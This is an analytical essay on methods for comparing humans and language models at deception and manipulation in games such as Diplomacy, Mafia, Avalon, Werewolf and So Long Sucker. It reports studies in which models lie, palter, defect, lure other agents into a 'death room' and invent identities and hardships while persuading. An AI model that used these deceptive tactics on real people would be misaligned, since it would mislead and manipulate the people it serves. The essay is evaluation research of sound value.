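# Comparing humans and AI in strategic games to evaluate machine manipulation

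## What is being compared: manipulation, games and human baselines

Some games reward players for misleading one another. In Diplomacy a player can gain by attacking an ally who trusts them, and in Mafia a hidden minority survives only as long as the majority suspects the wrong people. Researchers use such games to estimate whether people or language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are better at misleading other players.

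Published studies disagree about whether people or AI models deceive better. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) found people more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero, a Diplomacy program that Meta built around a language model. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) concluded that models deceive better than people do in Mafia. The findings conflict partly because the studies measured deception differently, and a player could do well on one measure and badly on the other. The Diplomacy study counted broken promises and messages that their senders had marked as lies, while the Mafia study counted how often a judge picked out the culprits.

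The AI player is a language-model agent, meaning a language model run by a program that shows it the state of the game and turns its output into messages and moves. Kao and colleagues wrote a program that uses three different prompts to have one model decide whether to speak now or wait, what to say, and whom to vote for. Any score therefore reflects both the model and the program.

### Lies, misleading truths and dropped promises

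In a turn of Diplomacy adapted from an example by Wongkamjan and colleagues, England offers to support a German fleet's move into Sweden, from where Germany can threaten Russia. Germany had planned to sail to the North Sea, but agrees. Both players then write their orders in secret, and everyone sees all the orders at once.

If the German fleet goes to Sweden, England has persuaded Germany. Persuasion means getting someone, honestly or dishonestly, to believe or do something they did not already believe or plan to do, and England's offer may have been entirely honest.

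Now suppose that Germany agrees while already planning to attack England in Norway. Germany's agreement is a lie under the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person so that they will believe it. Once the orders come out, it is also a broken commitment, which means saying one will make a move and then not making it, whether or not one meant to mislead.

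Germany can get the same result without lying. Suppose Russia proposed a joint attack on England, and Germany refused because it preferred to take Norway alone. Germany then truthfully tells England, "Russia wanted me to attack you, and I refused." England concludes that Norway is safe and sends its fleet elsewhere. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. It counts as deception, which means causing, or trying to cause, a belief one knows to be false. A fact-checker would miss it because the statement is true, and a count of broken commitments would miss it because Germany promised nothing.

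The opposite case is an honest promise that a player drops. Germany agrees to go to Sweden and means it, then notices a French threat and moves to Denmark instead without telling England. Germany broke a commitment but said nothing it believed to be false. Wongkamjan and colleagues still count this as deception, because the promise changed what England believed and may have changed what England did. It seems better to separate broken commitments from deception, since an honest change of plan shows no skill at misleading anyone. But if Germany kept quiet because it realised England was still relying on the promise, the silence was deceptive, since Germany deliberately let a false belief stand. The orders are the same in both versions, so a researcher can tell from a log of promises and moves that a player broke a commitment, but not from the log alone that the player deceived anyone.

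In strict philosophical usage, "deceiving" someone, unlike lying to them, requires that they end up believing something false. Research on games also needs to count failed attempts, so the definition above includes the words "trying to cause".

Manipulation is broader than deception. It means steering someone's beliefs or choices for the influencer's own ends by misleading or bypassing their judgement. A Diplomacy player who fails to convince an ally by argument, then brings up an old favour every turn in the hope of making them feel guilty enough to agree, may be manipulating the ally even if the ally holds no false belief. Both Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, and Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues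 also treat manipulation as a subset of persuasion, which fits the broad sense of persuasion given above, whereas Carroll and colleagues reserve "persuasion" for influence that the target notices and accepts.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main proposals into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. If manipulation is hidden influence, nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the target usually knows what is going on. The trickery account can include guilt trips, which trick the target into excessive guilt, but it still misses nagging and peer pressure. The pressure account covers nagging, but few of its defenders think it covers all manipulation. A study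 of games that looks only for false beliefs will therefore overlook a player who wins by wearing others down. The entry also suggests that trickery in games may not be wrong, so saying that a player manipulated someone in a game does not imply that the player did anything wrong.

For machines, the harder dispute is over intent. Carroll and colleagues give the case for requiring it. A system that is still trying out actions more or less at random during training might once happen to influence someone covertly and harmfully in a way its training would reward. Without an intent condition, this would count as manipulation, though it looks more like an accident. They propose that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This is hard to check. One formal test they review, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner,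 counts an action as intended roughly when the agent performed it, had alternatives, and could expect none of them to turn out better, according to its own model of the world and its own utility function. Researchers cannot readily extract either from a language model.

Human manipulators may not always intend to manipulate either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want the other person to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who showers neglectful relatives with extravagant gifts and makes them feel guilty, without consciously meaning to. If Joan is manipulating them, then a strict intent requirement would exclude some human manipulation too.

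The question of intent also arises in law. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, connect intent with the word "purposefully" in the European Union's ban on manipulative techniques, and argue that an intent condition separates such techniques from incidental influence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that, since a machine has no mind, one could instead impute intention from the designers, the product, the user, or effects that somebody should have foreseen. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system literally has beliefs or goals.

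A behavioural definition of this kind seems the only workable one for comparing people with models. Wongkamjan and colleagues could ask their human players to mark each outgoing message as truthful or deceptive, but they had no such marks for Cicero, so a test based on self-report would cover only the humans. For a model, "knows to be false" can mean just that its message implied the opposite of something the program had told it, such as that it was in the mafia, or of something it had already decided, such as to attack. This definition will count some mistakes as deception, especially when a weak model loses track of the game.

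### Attempts and effects

Propensity is how often a player attempts manipulation, whether or not it works. Efficacy is how far an attempt at influence changes what the target believes or does. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in experiments at Google DeepMind and found that the frequency of manipulative behaviour did not consistently predict its success.

Comparing skill at manipulation means comparing efficacy, or how well the attempts work. A player who lies every turn but is never believed has a high propensity to lie but little skill at it. Propensity can also change when a developer trains a model to avoid lying or a researcher instructs it to lie, but neither step shows how well its lies work.

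Efficacy can be measured per attempt or per game. Suppose, for example, that one player sends 40 misleading messages in a game and 4 of them change somebody's decision, while another sends 5 and also changes 4 decisions. Their success rates per attempt are 10% and 80%, but they had the same effect per game. The higher rate may reflect better lies or patience in waiting for an easy moment, which is arguably a skill too. A study that reports only one of these figures leaves out useful information.

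### Why researchers use games

Outside a game, it is hard to tell what a misleading message achieved, because nobody recorded what the target would otherwise have done and observers may disagree about what the speaker wanted. A game's rules fix the aim, so everyone knows what counts as a gain, and software logs each message, vote and order. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that a board game restricts the possible actions enough to make deception and persuasion measurable. A researcher can ask players for their planned moves before they talk, and then compare plans, promises and final orders.

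Games with secret roles also show who had a reason to deceive. In a social deduction game, an informed minority with hidden roles tries to mislead an uninformed majority. A secret role establishes only a motive, since members of the minority can say true things and members of the majority sometimes lie.

Games are also ethically convenient. Experimenters may not inflict real harm on their subjects to measure it, but people who play Mafia have agreed to let others try to fool them.

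In **Diplomacy**, seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 of them wins. Each turn, players negotiate freely in private, then submit secret orders that take effect simultaneously. All units are equally strong, so taking a defended province requires support from another unit, often another player's. Players therefore need allies, but each plays for an individual win. Deceit is most useful when an ally has relied on a promise and left a province undefended.

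Kao and colleagues use a version of **Mafia** (also called Werewolf) with 2 mafia and 8 bystanders. The mafia know each other, but the bystanders know only their own role. All players talk during the day and then vote one player out, and the mafia kill a bystander at night. The bystanders win if they vote out all the mafia, and the mafia win once they make up at least half of the survivors. The game has no board, so players have to pursue every strategy through talk. The mafia benefit from deceit throughout the day because they have to pass as bystanders and steer the vote towards a real bystander.

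In **Avalon**, five to ten players are secretly assigned to a good side or an evil side, and the evil players generally know each other. A rotating leader proposes a team for a quest, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. Team members then secretly play success or failure cards, and in most rounds one failure card makes the quest fail. The evil side wins if three quests fail. If three succeed, it can still win by naming Merlin, a good player who knew from the start who most of the evil players were. Both sides therefore have reason to deceive, since evil players benefit from posing as loyal and Merlin has to guide the good side while hiding how much he knows.

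**So Long Sucker** is a four-player game devised around 1950 by the mathematicians Hausner, Nash, Shapley and Shubik. Each player starts with chips of one colour and adds chips to piles on the table. When two chips of the same colour are played in a row on a pile, the player of that colour captures the pile, removes one of its chips from play and keeps the rest. A player who has no chips on their turn is out unless another player gives them one, and the last player left wins. Players may make any agreement, but the rules don't enforce it. A player can hardly win without help, and the winner has to abandon a helper at some point.

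Diplomacy and So Long Sucker have no hidden roles. Every player has a motive to deceive, so a player's seat or colour does not identify the deceiver the way a mafia card does.

### What a human baseline adds

In many studies, models play only against other models. If a model wins 70% of its games as a werewolf, it may be very good at lying, or the models playing the villagers may be easy to fool, and the win rate alone cannot show which. Ratings do not solve this problem, because chess-style ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change no prediction. People cannot be placed on such a scale until some of them play against the rated models. Kao and colleagues make this objection to Werewolf Arena, a benchmark that rates models only relative to each other.

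A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions, against which researchers compare a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological AI evaluations, requires developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. The same details are relevant to strategic games. In the Diplomacy study, the humans were paid players whom the researchers recruited from Diplomacy forums; in the Mafia study, they were American crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. A model's success against the crowd workers would be little evidence of how well it would do against the Diplomacy players.

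The quantity to estimate, then, is how much more or less a model changes a given kind of person's choices than a given kind of human player would, under the same conditions. In symbols, let *p*(M) be the rate at which the targets make the choice that the influencer wants when a model holds the influencer's seat, *p*(H) the rate when a human player holds it, and *p*(0) the rate when nobody tries to influence them. The model's effect is *p*(M) − *p*(0) and the human's is *p*(H) − *p*(0). The difference between the effects is

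*D* = [*p*(M) − *p*(0)] − [*p*(H) − *p*(0)] = *p*(M) − *p*(H).

The uninfluenced rate, which is the hardest of the three to observe, cancels out of the difference *D* but not out of a ratio of the two effects. Suppose, again with invented figures, that bystanders in Mafia vote for an innocent player 84% of the time against model mafia and 80% against human mafia. *D* is 4 percentage points whatever the uninfluenced rate is. If that rate is 74%, the model's effect is 10 points and the human effect is 6, so the model's is about 1.7 times as large. If the rate is 78%, the effects are 6 and 2 points, and the model's is three times as large. Claims that a model is "twice as manipulative" as a person therefore need a no-influence condition to measure this rate.

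The cancellation works only if the targets and conditions stay the same while the influencer changes, and the common designs meet this requirement to different degrees. At a mixed table, where people fill some seats and models fill others, people do face the models. Researchers can then compare the fraction of seats the models fill (seat share) with the fraction of games they win (win share). With equal skill and balanced seats the two match, so models that fill four of seven seats should win about 57% of games. But models can win through good tactics as easily as through good lies. Other studies give transcripts to a detector, a person or model that guesses who was deceiving. Kao and colleagues did this with games played entirely by models and games played entirely by people, so the targets changed along with the deceivers, and no person had to decide whether to believe a model.

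## Choosing who plays whom

Whether a study can tell a good liar from an easy victim depends on who plays whom. Besides mixed groups, researchers have used two arrangements. In separate pools, as in the Mafia study, people play only people and models play only models. In a substitution design, a model replaces one deceiver in an otherwise human game.

### Four pairings of deceiver and target

The deceiver and the target can each be a human or an AI, which makes four pairings. The table gives an invented success rate for each pairing. A deceiver succeeds when the target makes the choice the deceiver wants, such as voting out an innocent player.

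| Deceiver | Human targets | Model targets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% | 70% |
| Model | 30% | 60% |

A researcher with separate pools observes only people deceiving people (40%) and models deceiving models (60%), so models appear to be 20 points better at it. Yet in both columns the model does 10 points worse than the person. It looks better only because the models in this example are much easier to fool. With the deceiver's letter first and the target's second,

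MM − HH = (MH − HH) + (MM − MH),

or 20 = −10 + 30. The first bracket is the difference *D* defined earlier, a model's advantage over a person against the same human targets. The second is the extra gullibility of model targets. Playing more games in separate pools makes the sum more precise, but never splits it into its two parts.

So the left-hand column shows who is better at deceiving people, while the right-hand column only shows who is better at deceiving models. The two rankings may differ, because a lie that works on one listener can fail on another. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) had teams of models play Avalon against each other, with 20 games per pairing. Against a Good team of o4-mini, an OpenAI model, an Evil team of DeepSeek-R1 won 75% of its games and an Evil team of o4-mini won 50%. Against a Good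 team using ReCon, a method that prompts a model to consider the game from its opponents' perspective, DeepSeek-R1 won 50% and o4-mini won 75%. With so few games, this reversal may be chance.

The same study includes people in the right-hand column. Its agent, GRAIL, combines a language model with a probability model that tracks how likely each player is to be Evil. By the end of games against Evil models, GRAIL identified the players' roles with high confidence. Against Evil people, it still told the two sides apart, but with less confidence, which Rahimirad and colleagues took as a sign that people are more competent deceivers than language-model agents. This inference is sounder than one drawn from separate pools of targets, because GRAIL was the target both times. However, it concerns only who is harder for GRAIL to identify, and the human games also had a person on the Good side, which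 may have changed the discussion. The researchers also warn that differences between the prompts for Good and Evil agents hinder a direct comparison.

### Separate pools

Separate pools are popular because they take less work. Researchers can reuse recorded human games, and they don't have to disguise the models or slow them down to a human typing speed. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) used this approach for Secret Hitler, a social deduction game in which a hidden fascist minority tries to take over a liberal government. It compared the models' games with those of humans and simple rule-based players, and found that the models talked better than they played and had particular trouble in the fascist role.

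If model deceivers do worse against models than human deceivers do against humans, and models are at least as easy to fool as people, then the model deceivers would presumably do worse against people too. But when models do better, as in the Mafia study, their whole lead could be due to the model targets being more gullible.

The assumption about gullibility needs its own evidence, though, and so does the assumption that the result depends on deceit. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors kill off a crew that is trying to finish its tasks. Copies of Llama 3.2 played every role. Impostors won more often than the crew, and adding impostors sharply increased their advantage. Their deceptive statements, mostly vague answers rather than outright lies, rarely improved their chances,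 so a high impostor win rate in games like these mostly reflects the rules.

People can also beat models at strategy games without communicating. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing limited resources. Each player split 100 campaign trips among nine states. In every match, the player with more trips to a state won it, and the player with more states won the match. Players submitted their allocations in advance and could not communicate. The first tournament had only human players, with 205 valid entries. The second and third added strategies from language models to the human pool, and the third had 207 human and 207 model strategies. None of the tournaments had only models. People took all the top ten places in both mixed tournaments.

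Good play in Blotto requires guessing what others will do. The obvious plan is an even split of 11 trips per state. A player can beat it by giving up a state or two and reinforcing the rest, but opponents can then adapt to that plan too. People most often concentrated on five states and kept a few trips in the other four, which worked well. The models were more predictable. In the third tournament, 43% of their numbers ended in a 1, probably because many plans started from the even split. Such a weakness could also make a model lose games of Diplomacy, and an observer who looked only at the results might blame the losses on poor lying.

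The paper's headline finding is that people outperform language models, but the models' scores varied widely. In the third tournament each of the 414 entries played every other entry once for one point, so the average score has to be 206.5. Weighting the published average for each model by its number of entries gives about 175 for the models as a group, which means people averaged about 238. But Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 about 291, GPT-5 about 277 and o3 about 268. These four, the strongest models of late 2025, all did better than the average person, though none came near the winner's 357. Much smaller models lowered the group's average, such as a Llama model with one billion parameters that averaged 72. A pool of "models" therefore needs describing as much as a pool of "humans" does.

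### Mixed tables blend two skills

To win at a mixed table, a player has to deceive others and see through their deceit. For example, in seven-player Werewolf with two werewolves, a person and a model might have the following invented win rates.

| Player | As werewolf | As villager | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80% | 42% | 52.9% |
| Model | 60% | 50% | 52.9% |

A player who draws roles at random is a werewolf in two games out of seven, so the overall figures are equal (2/7 × 80 + 5/7 × 42 = 2/7 × 60 + 5/7 × 50). A researcher who published only the last column would report a tie, even though the person is much better at deceiving and the model is better at detecting deception. Reporting results by role helps in Werewolf, but not in Diplomacy or So Long Sucker, where every player both deceives and tries to detect deception throughout the game.

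The volunteers' mix of experience affects a Werewolf result in *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), in which people won 40% of their games and model agents won between 21% and 44%. Ten of the 16 volunteers had played Werewolf before, four only knew the rules, and two were new to it. Each volunteer played five games with six agents, for a total of 80 games.

The agents came from several earlier papers. ReAct, the simplest, prompts a model to write out its reasoning before it acts. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced SLA, in which a language model proposes several moves or statements and a separately trained program chooses among them. LSPO, from *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), makes the choice easier to learn by grouping possible statements into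 a limited set of strategies. To track LSPO's progress, its developers had successive versions play 100 games each against the final one. The results rank the versions but do not compare them with people.

Zhang and colleagues added a Refiner, a small model that rewords another agent's statements to influence the next speaker. During its training, the main model lists three replies from the next player that would be desirable for the agent and three that would be undesirable. Another model estimates how likely each reply is after a given wording. Training rewards wordings that make the desirable replies more likely and the undesirable ones less likely. All the listeners in training were models, so the games with volunteers also tested whether the effect carried over to people.

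| Player | Win rate with one person at the table | Win rate among agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 40.0% | – |
| ReAct | 20.7% | 35.0% |
| ReCon | 23.1% | 36.3% |
| SLA | 39.0% | 36.7% |
| LSPO | 41.3% | 38.6% |
| ReAct with Refiner | 28.8% | 39.7% |
| LSPO with Refiner | 44.1% | 44.7% |

The volunteers' 40% win rate is about average for this game. In games among agents, win rates ranged from 67% to 84% as werewolves but only 18% to 29% as villagers, depending on the agent. Since five of the seven players are on the villagers' side, the average player wins about 38% of games. In games with a person, the six agents averaged about 33%, so the volunteers did better than most of the agents they played.

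Zhang and colleagues concluded that their best agent surpassed the human volunteers. The gap in win rate is 4 percentage points, but with 80 games, the margin of error on the volunteers' win rate alone is about 10 points either way. Luck in role assignment could also produce most of the gap. On average, random assignment would make the volunteers werewolves in about 23 of the 80 games. Judging from the agents' results by role, playing werewolves in 28 games instead would raise the volunteers' win rate by about 3 points without any change in skill.

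Even with thousands of games, this setup would not show whether humans or agents are better at deceiving people. Whenever the volunteer was a werewolf, the partner and all five targets were agents, so no game had a person deceiving other people. The volunteers' games as werewolves therefore belong in the table's right-hand column.

If good deceivers were always good at resisting deceit, the blend would matter less, because either skill would predict the other. Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim (2026) tested something close to this in *AREG*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. In their Adversarial Resource Extraction Game, one model poses as a friendly fundraiser and has up to ten turns to talk another model out of a private budget of $100. A third model referees and counts only explicit, unconditional promises of money. Eight models each played every other model five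 times in each role, for a total of 280 games without any people. Each model received one rating for extracting money and another for keeping it.

The two ratings correlated only weakly (ρ = 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at fundraising and fifth at resisting, while GPT-5.2 ranked first at resisting and fifth at fundraising. Sakhawat and colleagues concluded that the two are distinct capabilities, but eight models are too few to establish this. The correlation does not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.42), but by a standard approximation the data are also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, and a value of 0.8 would mean that the two skills are closely related.

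The positive figure also depends entirely on the two weakest models, Qwen3 Next and Mixtral, which took the last two places in both rankings. Without them, the correlation is −0.54. This figure is even less reliable, especially since three of the six remaining fundraisers are rated within three points of one another and could easily change places. Still, it suggests that weak models are bad at both persuading and resisting, and that a capable model's skill at persuading is a poor guide to its skill at resisting. The game measures persuasion in general, but some of that persuasion was deceitful. Models that refused to act as scammers invented identities, credentials and hardships when told to be friendly fundraisers.

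*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a game with impostors and crewmates. Mirakhor measured how well models detected and deceived each other, and compared the results with ratings based on who won. The ratings tracked how well crewmates detected impostors, but did not reflect the impostors' skill at deception at all. On a model-only leaderboard that ranks players by wins, a model could therefore rise by getting better at detection without getting better at deception.

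### Replacing one deceiver with a model

A substitution design fills the left-hand column directly. The researcher runs games among people, then runs the same games with a model in place of one human deceiver, and compares how well the deceiver does. If the human players come from the same population and the rules are the same, the difference in the deceiver's performance is *D*.

An early example is *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023), which tested an agent called Deep Wolf in five-player games. Some games had five people, and others had four people and Deep Wolf. In the mixed games, people won 52% of their games as the werewolf and Deep Wolf won 29%. They were nearly level as ordinary villagers, at 55% and 56%, so a combined score would have made the agent's weakness at deceit look smaller. The figures rest on few games, since many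 players had win rates of exactly 0 or 100% in a role. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because human werewolves had Deep Wolf as one of their targets, while Deep Wolf played the werewolf against people only. The games among five people would have been the better baseline.

Xu and colleagues came closest to testing all four combinations of human or AI player with human or AI opponents. They recruited 160 people for seven-player Werewolf, put either a person or their agent in one seat, and filled the other six with either all agents or all people. They reported werewolf and villager results separately. Their agent did better than people in the same seat when the other players were agents, but only about as well when the other players were people. A study that used only agents in the other seats would therefore have missed that the agent had no clear advantage among people. The players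 knew which of them was the AI, which may have made it harder for the agent to pass as a villager, and a similar win rate does not establish equal skill. The model behind the agent is also several generations old, so the study is now more useful for how it assigned seats than for its result.

Rahimirad and colleagues instead substituted agents for players on the Good side in Avalon. GRAIL plays only Good characters, and the researchers left out special roles such as Merlin so that it would never need to deceive anyone. In each game, two people played Evil against a Good team of three agents and one person. None of the participants knew AI was involved. The Good team won 67% of 15 games with GRAIL and 27% of 15 games with o4-mini, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

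The paper calls GRAIL the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. The results concern resisting deceit and don't show how well a model can deceive people. The wins are limited evidence even of resistance, because no all-human Good team played for comparison. Two novices on the Evil side might also have lost ten of 15 games to four people. The votes on proposed teams are better evidence, because both GRAIL and the human players on the Good side cast them. GRAIL was significantly better at approving teams without an Evil member and rejecting teams with one.

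*Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, put the models on the Evil side instead. It describes Avalon games in three randomised conditions that varied the number of AI agents on the Evil team. Evil teams with AI agents did far worse than all-human ones, and the team of one person and one agent did worst. The abstract gives neither the number of games nor the win rates, so we can't tell from it how large the gap was or how much of it could be chance. The study is still more relevant than the Mafia transcripts to whether humans or AI are better at deceiving people, and unlike the transcripts, it suggests that humans are.

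It is odd that the mixed team came last. If the only difference is that agents lie less well than people, a team with one agent should place between the other two. Suppose a person escapes suspicion 80% of the time and an agent 60% of the time, independently of each other. If both Evil players must escape for their side to win, two people win 64% of games, a mixed pair 48% and two agents 36%. If only one must escape, the figures are 96%, 92% and 84%. The mixed pair is in the middle both times, so its last place means either that the partners worked badly together or that the study had too few games to rank the teams reliably.

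Poor teamwork is a plausible explanation. If both Evil players on an Avalon quest play a failure card when one would have been enough, the others learn that two members of that team are Evil. The partners can't discuss this in front of everyone else, so they have to guess which of them will hold back. Two people may share a sense of how to do this, and two copies of the same model may reason alike, but a person and a model could easily guess wrong about each other. One partner's poor deceit could also expose the other, for example if the person defends the agent after the other players have noticed its clumsy lie.

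Rahimirad and colleagues saw no such dip when they mixed two kinds of agent on the Good side. As they replaced four ReCon agents with GRAIL one at a time, the team's average win rate rose from 20% to 23%, 43%, 65% and 68%. This is weak evidence about Evil partners, because Good players don't know who their teammates are and have no secret to protect. But it does show that substitution studies can underrate a good player with weak teammates. The first GRAIL agent raised the win rate by only 3 points, so a researcher judging it by the team's results would have thought it barely better than the three ReCon agents beside it.

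Randomly varying the number of agents cannot by itself show whether they lie badly or coordinate badly, because an all-AI team may lose for either reason. A game with a single deceiver avoids the problem. In Avalon, researchers could ask the Good players after every round how strongly they suspect each player. If they suspect the agent early and its human partner only later, the agent's lies are probably failing. If they suspect neither until two failure cards turn up on the same quest, the partners have a coordination problem, and the agent may be lying well.

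## Choosing the game and filling the seats

The game must reward deception. If players can win without deceiving anyone, even well-chosen opponents won't make it a useful test. Players must also be able to influence each other's decisions by talking, and luck and calculation should not decide so much of the outcome that talk has little effect. The models should not know the game much better than the people do.

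### Testing whether a game is suitable

To test whether deceit helps a player win, a researcher can make one player more deceptive and count its wins. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this in a four-player conquest game based on Risk. Each player has a secret pair of regions to capture, sees only the territory it holds or borders, and may open one private negotiation per turn. Agents with the standard prompt won 22.2% of games from 162 starting positions, and agents told to deceive when necessary won 32.7%. But agents told to push for deals in their own favour won 30.9%, only about three games fewer. Deceit seems to help players win this game, though perhaps no more than hard bargaining does.

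Barring a player from talking also tests whether talk matters. An agent that could neither start nor receive negotiations won 12.3% of its games, about ten percentage points less than usual. Avalon looks less suitable by this test. *Friend or foe?*, an article from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, describes DeepRole, an Avalon program that had no language ability and ignored all messages. It still competed successfully online against human enthusiasts, who could chat freely. A model that does well at Avalon may therefore just be good at drawing inferences from the votes.

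In the Risk-like game, dice decide the attacks, so a player can lie well and still lose the battle, and researchers need more games to tell good liars from bad ones. So Long Sucker has no dice, but all its chips are visible, so the greater worry is that players may win by calculation rather than deceit. De Carufel and Jerade (2024), in *So Long Sucker*, analysed the end of the game, when two players remain, and worked out when one can force a win whatever the other says. They also show a four-player position in which only a deal can guarantee a capture, so deceit has most scope before the last two players are left. Sharan (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on the game and reported that they learned legal play but only partial strategic awareness. This may reflect the limits of the algorithms as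 much as the importance of talk.

Familiarity with a game is harder to equalise. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) argue that games like Diplomacy and Avalon have so many strategy guides online that a model may be repeating advice from its training data, so they invented a new one. But an obscure game can also disadvantage people if nobody teaches it to them. In *Which AI Lies Best?*, a January 2026 thread on the forum Hacker News, a developer who posts as lout332 announced a web version of So Long Sucker. One visitor complained that the site didn't include the rules, and lout332 then added an explanation.

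### Assigned and chosen deceit

Mafia assigns the deceptive role at random, so a reluctant liar must lie roughly as often as an eager one. In LieCraft, five players secretly choose whether to cooperate or defect at the start of each of three missions. Cooperators score by playing helpful cards and exposing defectors. Defectors know everyone's role and earn a bonus for sabotaging the mission without being identified. The same rules are used with ten themes, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company.

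Olson and colleagues ran over 1,000 games with twelve models and no human players. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected 5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%. These rates are an imperfect measure of willingness to deceive, because the researchers gave defecting a higher average score to compensate for its risk. A model may defect often to maximise its score, or rarely because it is cautious.

Claude was also the most successful defector, but this is hard to interpret because players chose their own role. It defected in about a quarter of cases in the fantasy theme and in a criminal theme where the defector helps the police, and almost never elsewhere. If the themes had equal numbers of games, these two accounted for over 90% of its defections. Gemini defected at least 71% of the time in every theme. Players also saw the possible rewards before choosing. Claude may be better at deceiving, or it may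 have deceived only when conditions were favourable.

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, also left agents free to choose whether to deceive. Four agents must split up among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent alone with food scores 2 points, two who share it score 1 each, and three or more get nothing. Entering the death room loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, and its instructions call this knowledge secret but never tell it to deceive.

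Eight models each played the informed agent 49 times against the same mix of opponents. The researchers classed 73% of these 392 runs as deceptive, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 suggested the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs, which is clearly an attempt to mislead. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the death room. The researchers' definition is broad enough to count silence as deception. Silence leaves others ignorant without necessarily giving them a false belief, so 73% is probably too high by the definition given earlier.

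In its basic form, Four Bridges would be a poor test of skill, because deceit made little difference. The informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of runs, and that rate varied little between honest and deceptive behaviour. Even when it named the death room, at least one other agent walked into it in 81% of runs, compared with 95% of all other runs.

Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, without saying who. GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate fell from 90% to 0%, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 100% to 18%. Warnings also began to work, and only one of 229 honest runs had a victim. Since one added sentence can change the result this much, a comparison of propensity between people and models would need to give both exactly the same instructions.

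Researchers can better compare skill at deception by assigning the deceptive role, or by telling randomly chosen players to deceive if the game has no such role. To compare propensity to deceive, they need to let players choose whether to do it. Because So Long Sucker gives players that choice, its win rates reflect both how often they deceive and how well they do it.

### So Long Sucker with only models

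After placing a chip, a player in So Long Sucker usually chooses who moves next from the players whose colour is not in that pile. Players may also give away captured chips of other colours. De Carufel and Jerade give an example in which Yellow is low on chips. Red asks Yellow to place a blue chip on an empty pile and hand over the move, and promises a yellow chip in return. Yellow does so. Red then captures a pile containing a yellow chip and gives that chip to Yellow, but could have kept it.

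The game's inventors thought it depended almost entirely on bargaining and persuasiveness. Hausner, Nash and colleagues (1964), in *So Long Sucker*, wrote that breaking an agreement "may be to the advantage of a player" at some point. The developer of the web version claimed that winning mathematically requires betrayal. A commenter on the developer's forum post *So Long Sucker* pointed out that even if it does, betrayal need not involve deception, because a player could offer deals that openly leave room for a later betrayal.

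In January 2026 lout332 had four models play one another: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The developer reported the results in two write-ups, both titled *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. The first covers only games between models, and the second adds games against people. The two write-ups give different results for the longest version of the game.

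| Model | 3 chips each | 5 chips each | 7 chips, first write-up | 7 chips, second write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The first write-up counts 162 games and the second 146. The difference is 16, which is also the number of games that four copies of Gemini played against each other. Leaving these out should not affect Gemini's win rate against other models, unless the first write-up counted them as Gemini wins by mistake. Every seven-chip percentage is a multiple of ten, which suggests there may have been only ten mixed games of this length. If Gemini won seven of them, adding 16 automatic wins would give it 23 out of 26, or 88%, while GPT-OSS would drop from 20% to 8%. Those rates are close to the first write-up's 90% and 10%, but this explanation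 is only a guess. The developer may instead have rescored or replaced a few games. With ten games, changing two results would be enough to turn 70% into 90%. The developer put the game logs online, so a recount could settle the question.

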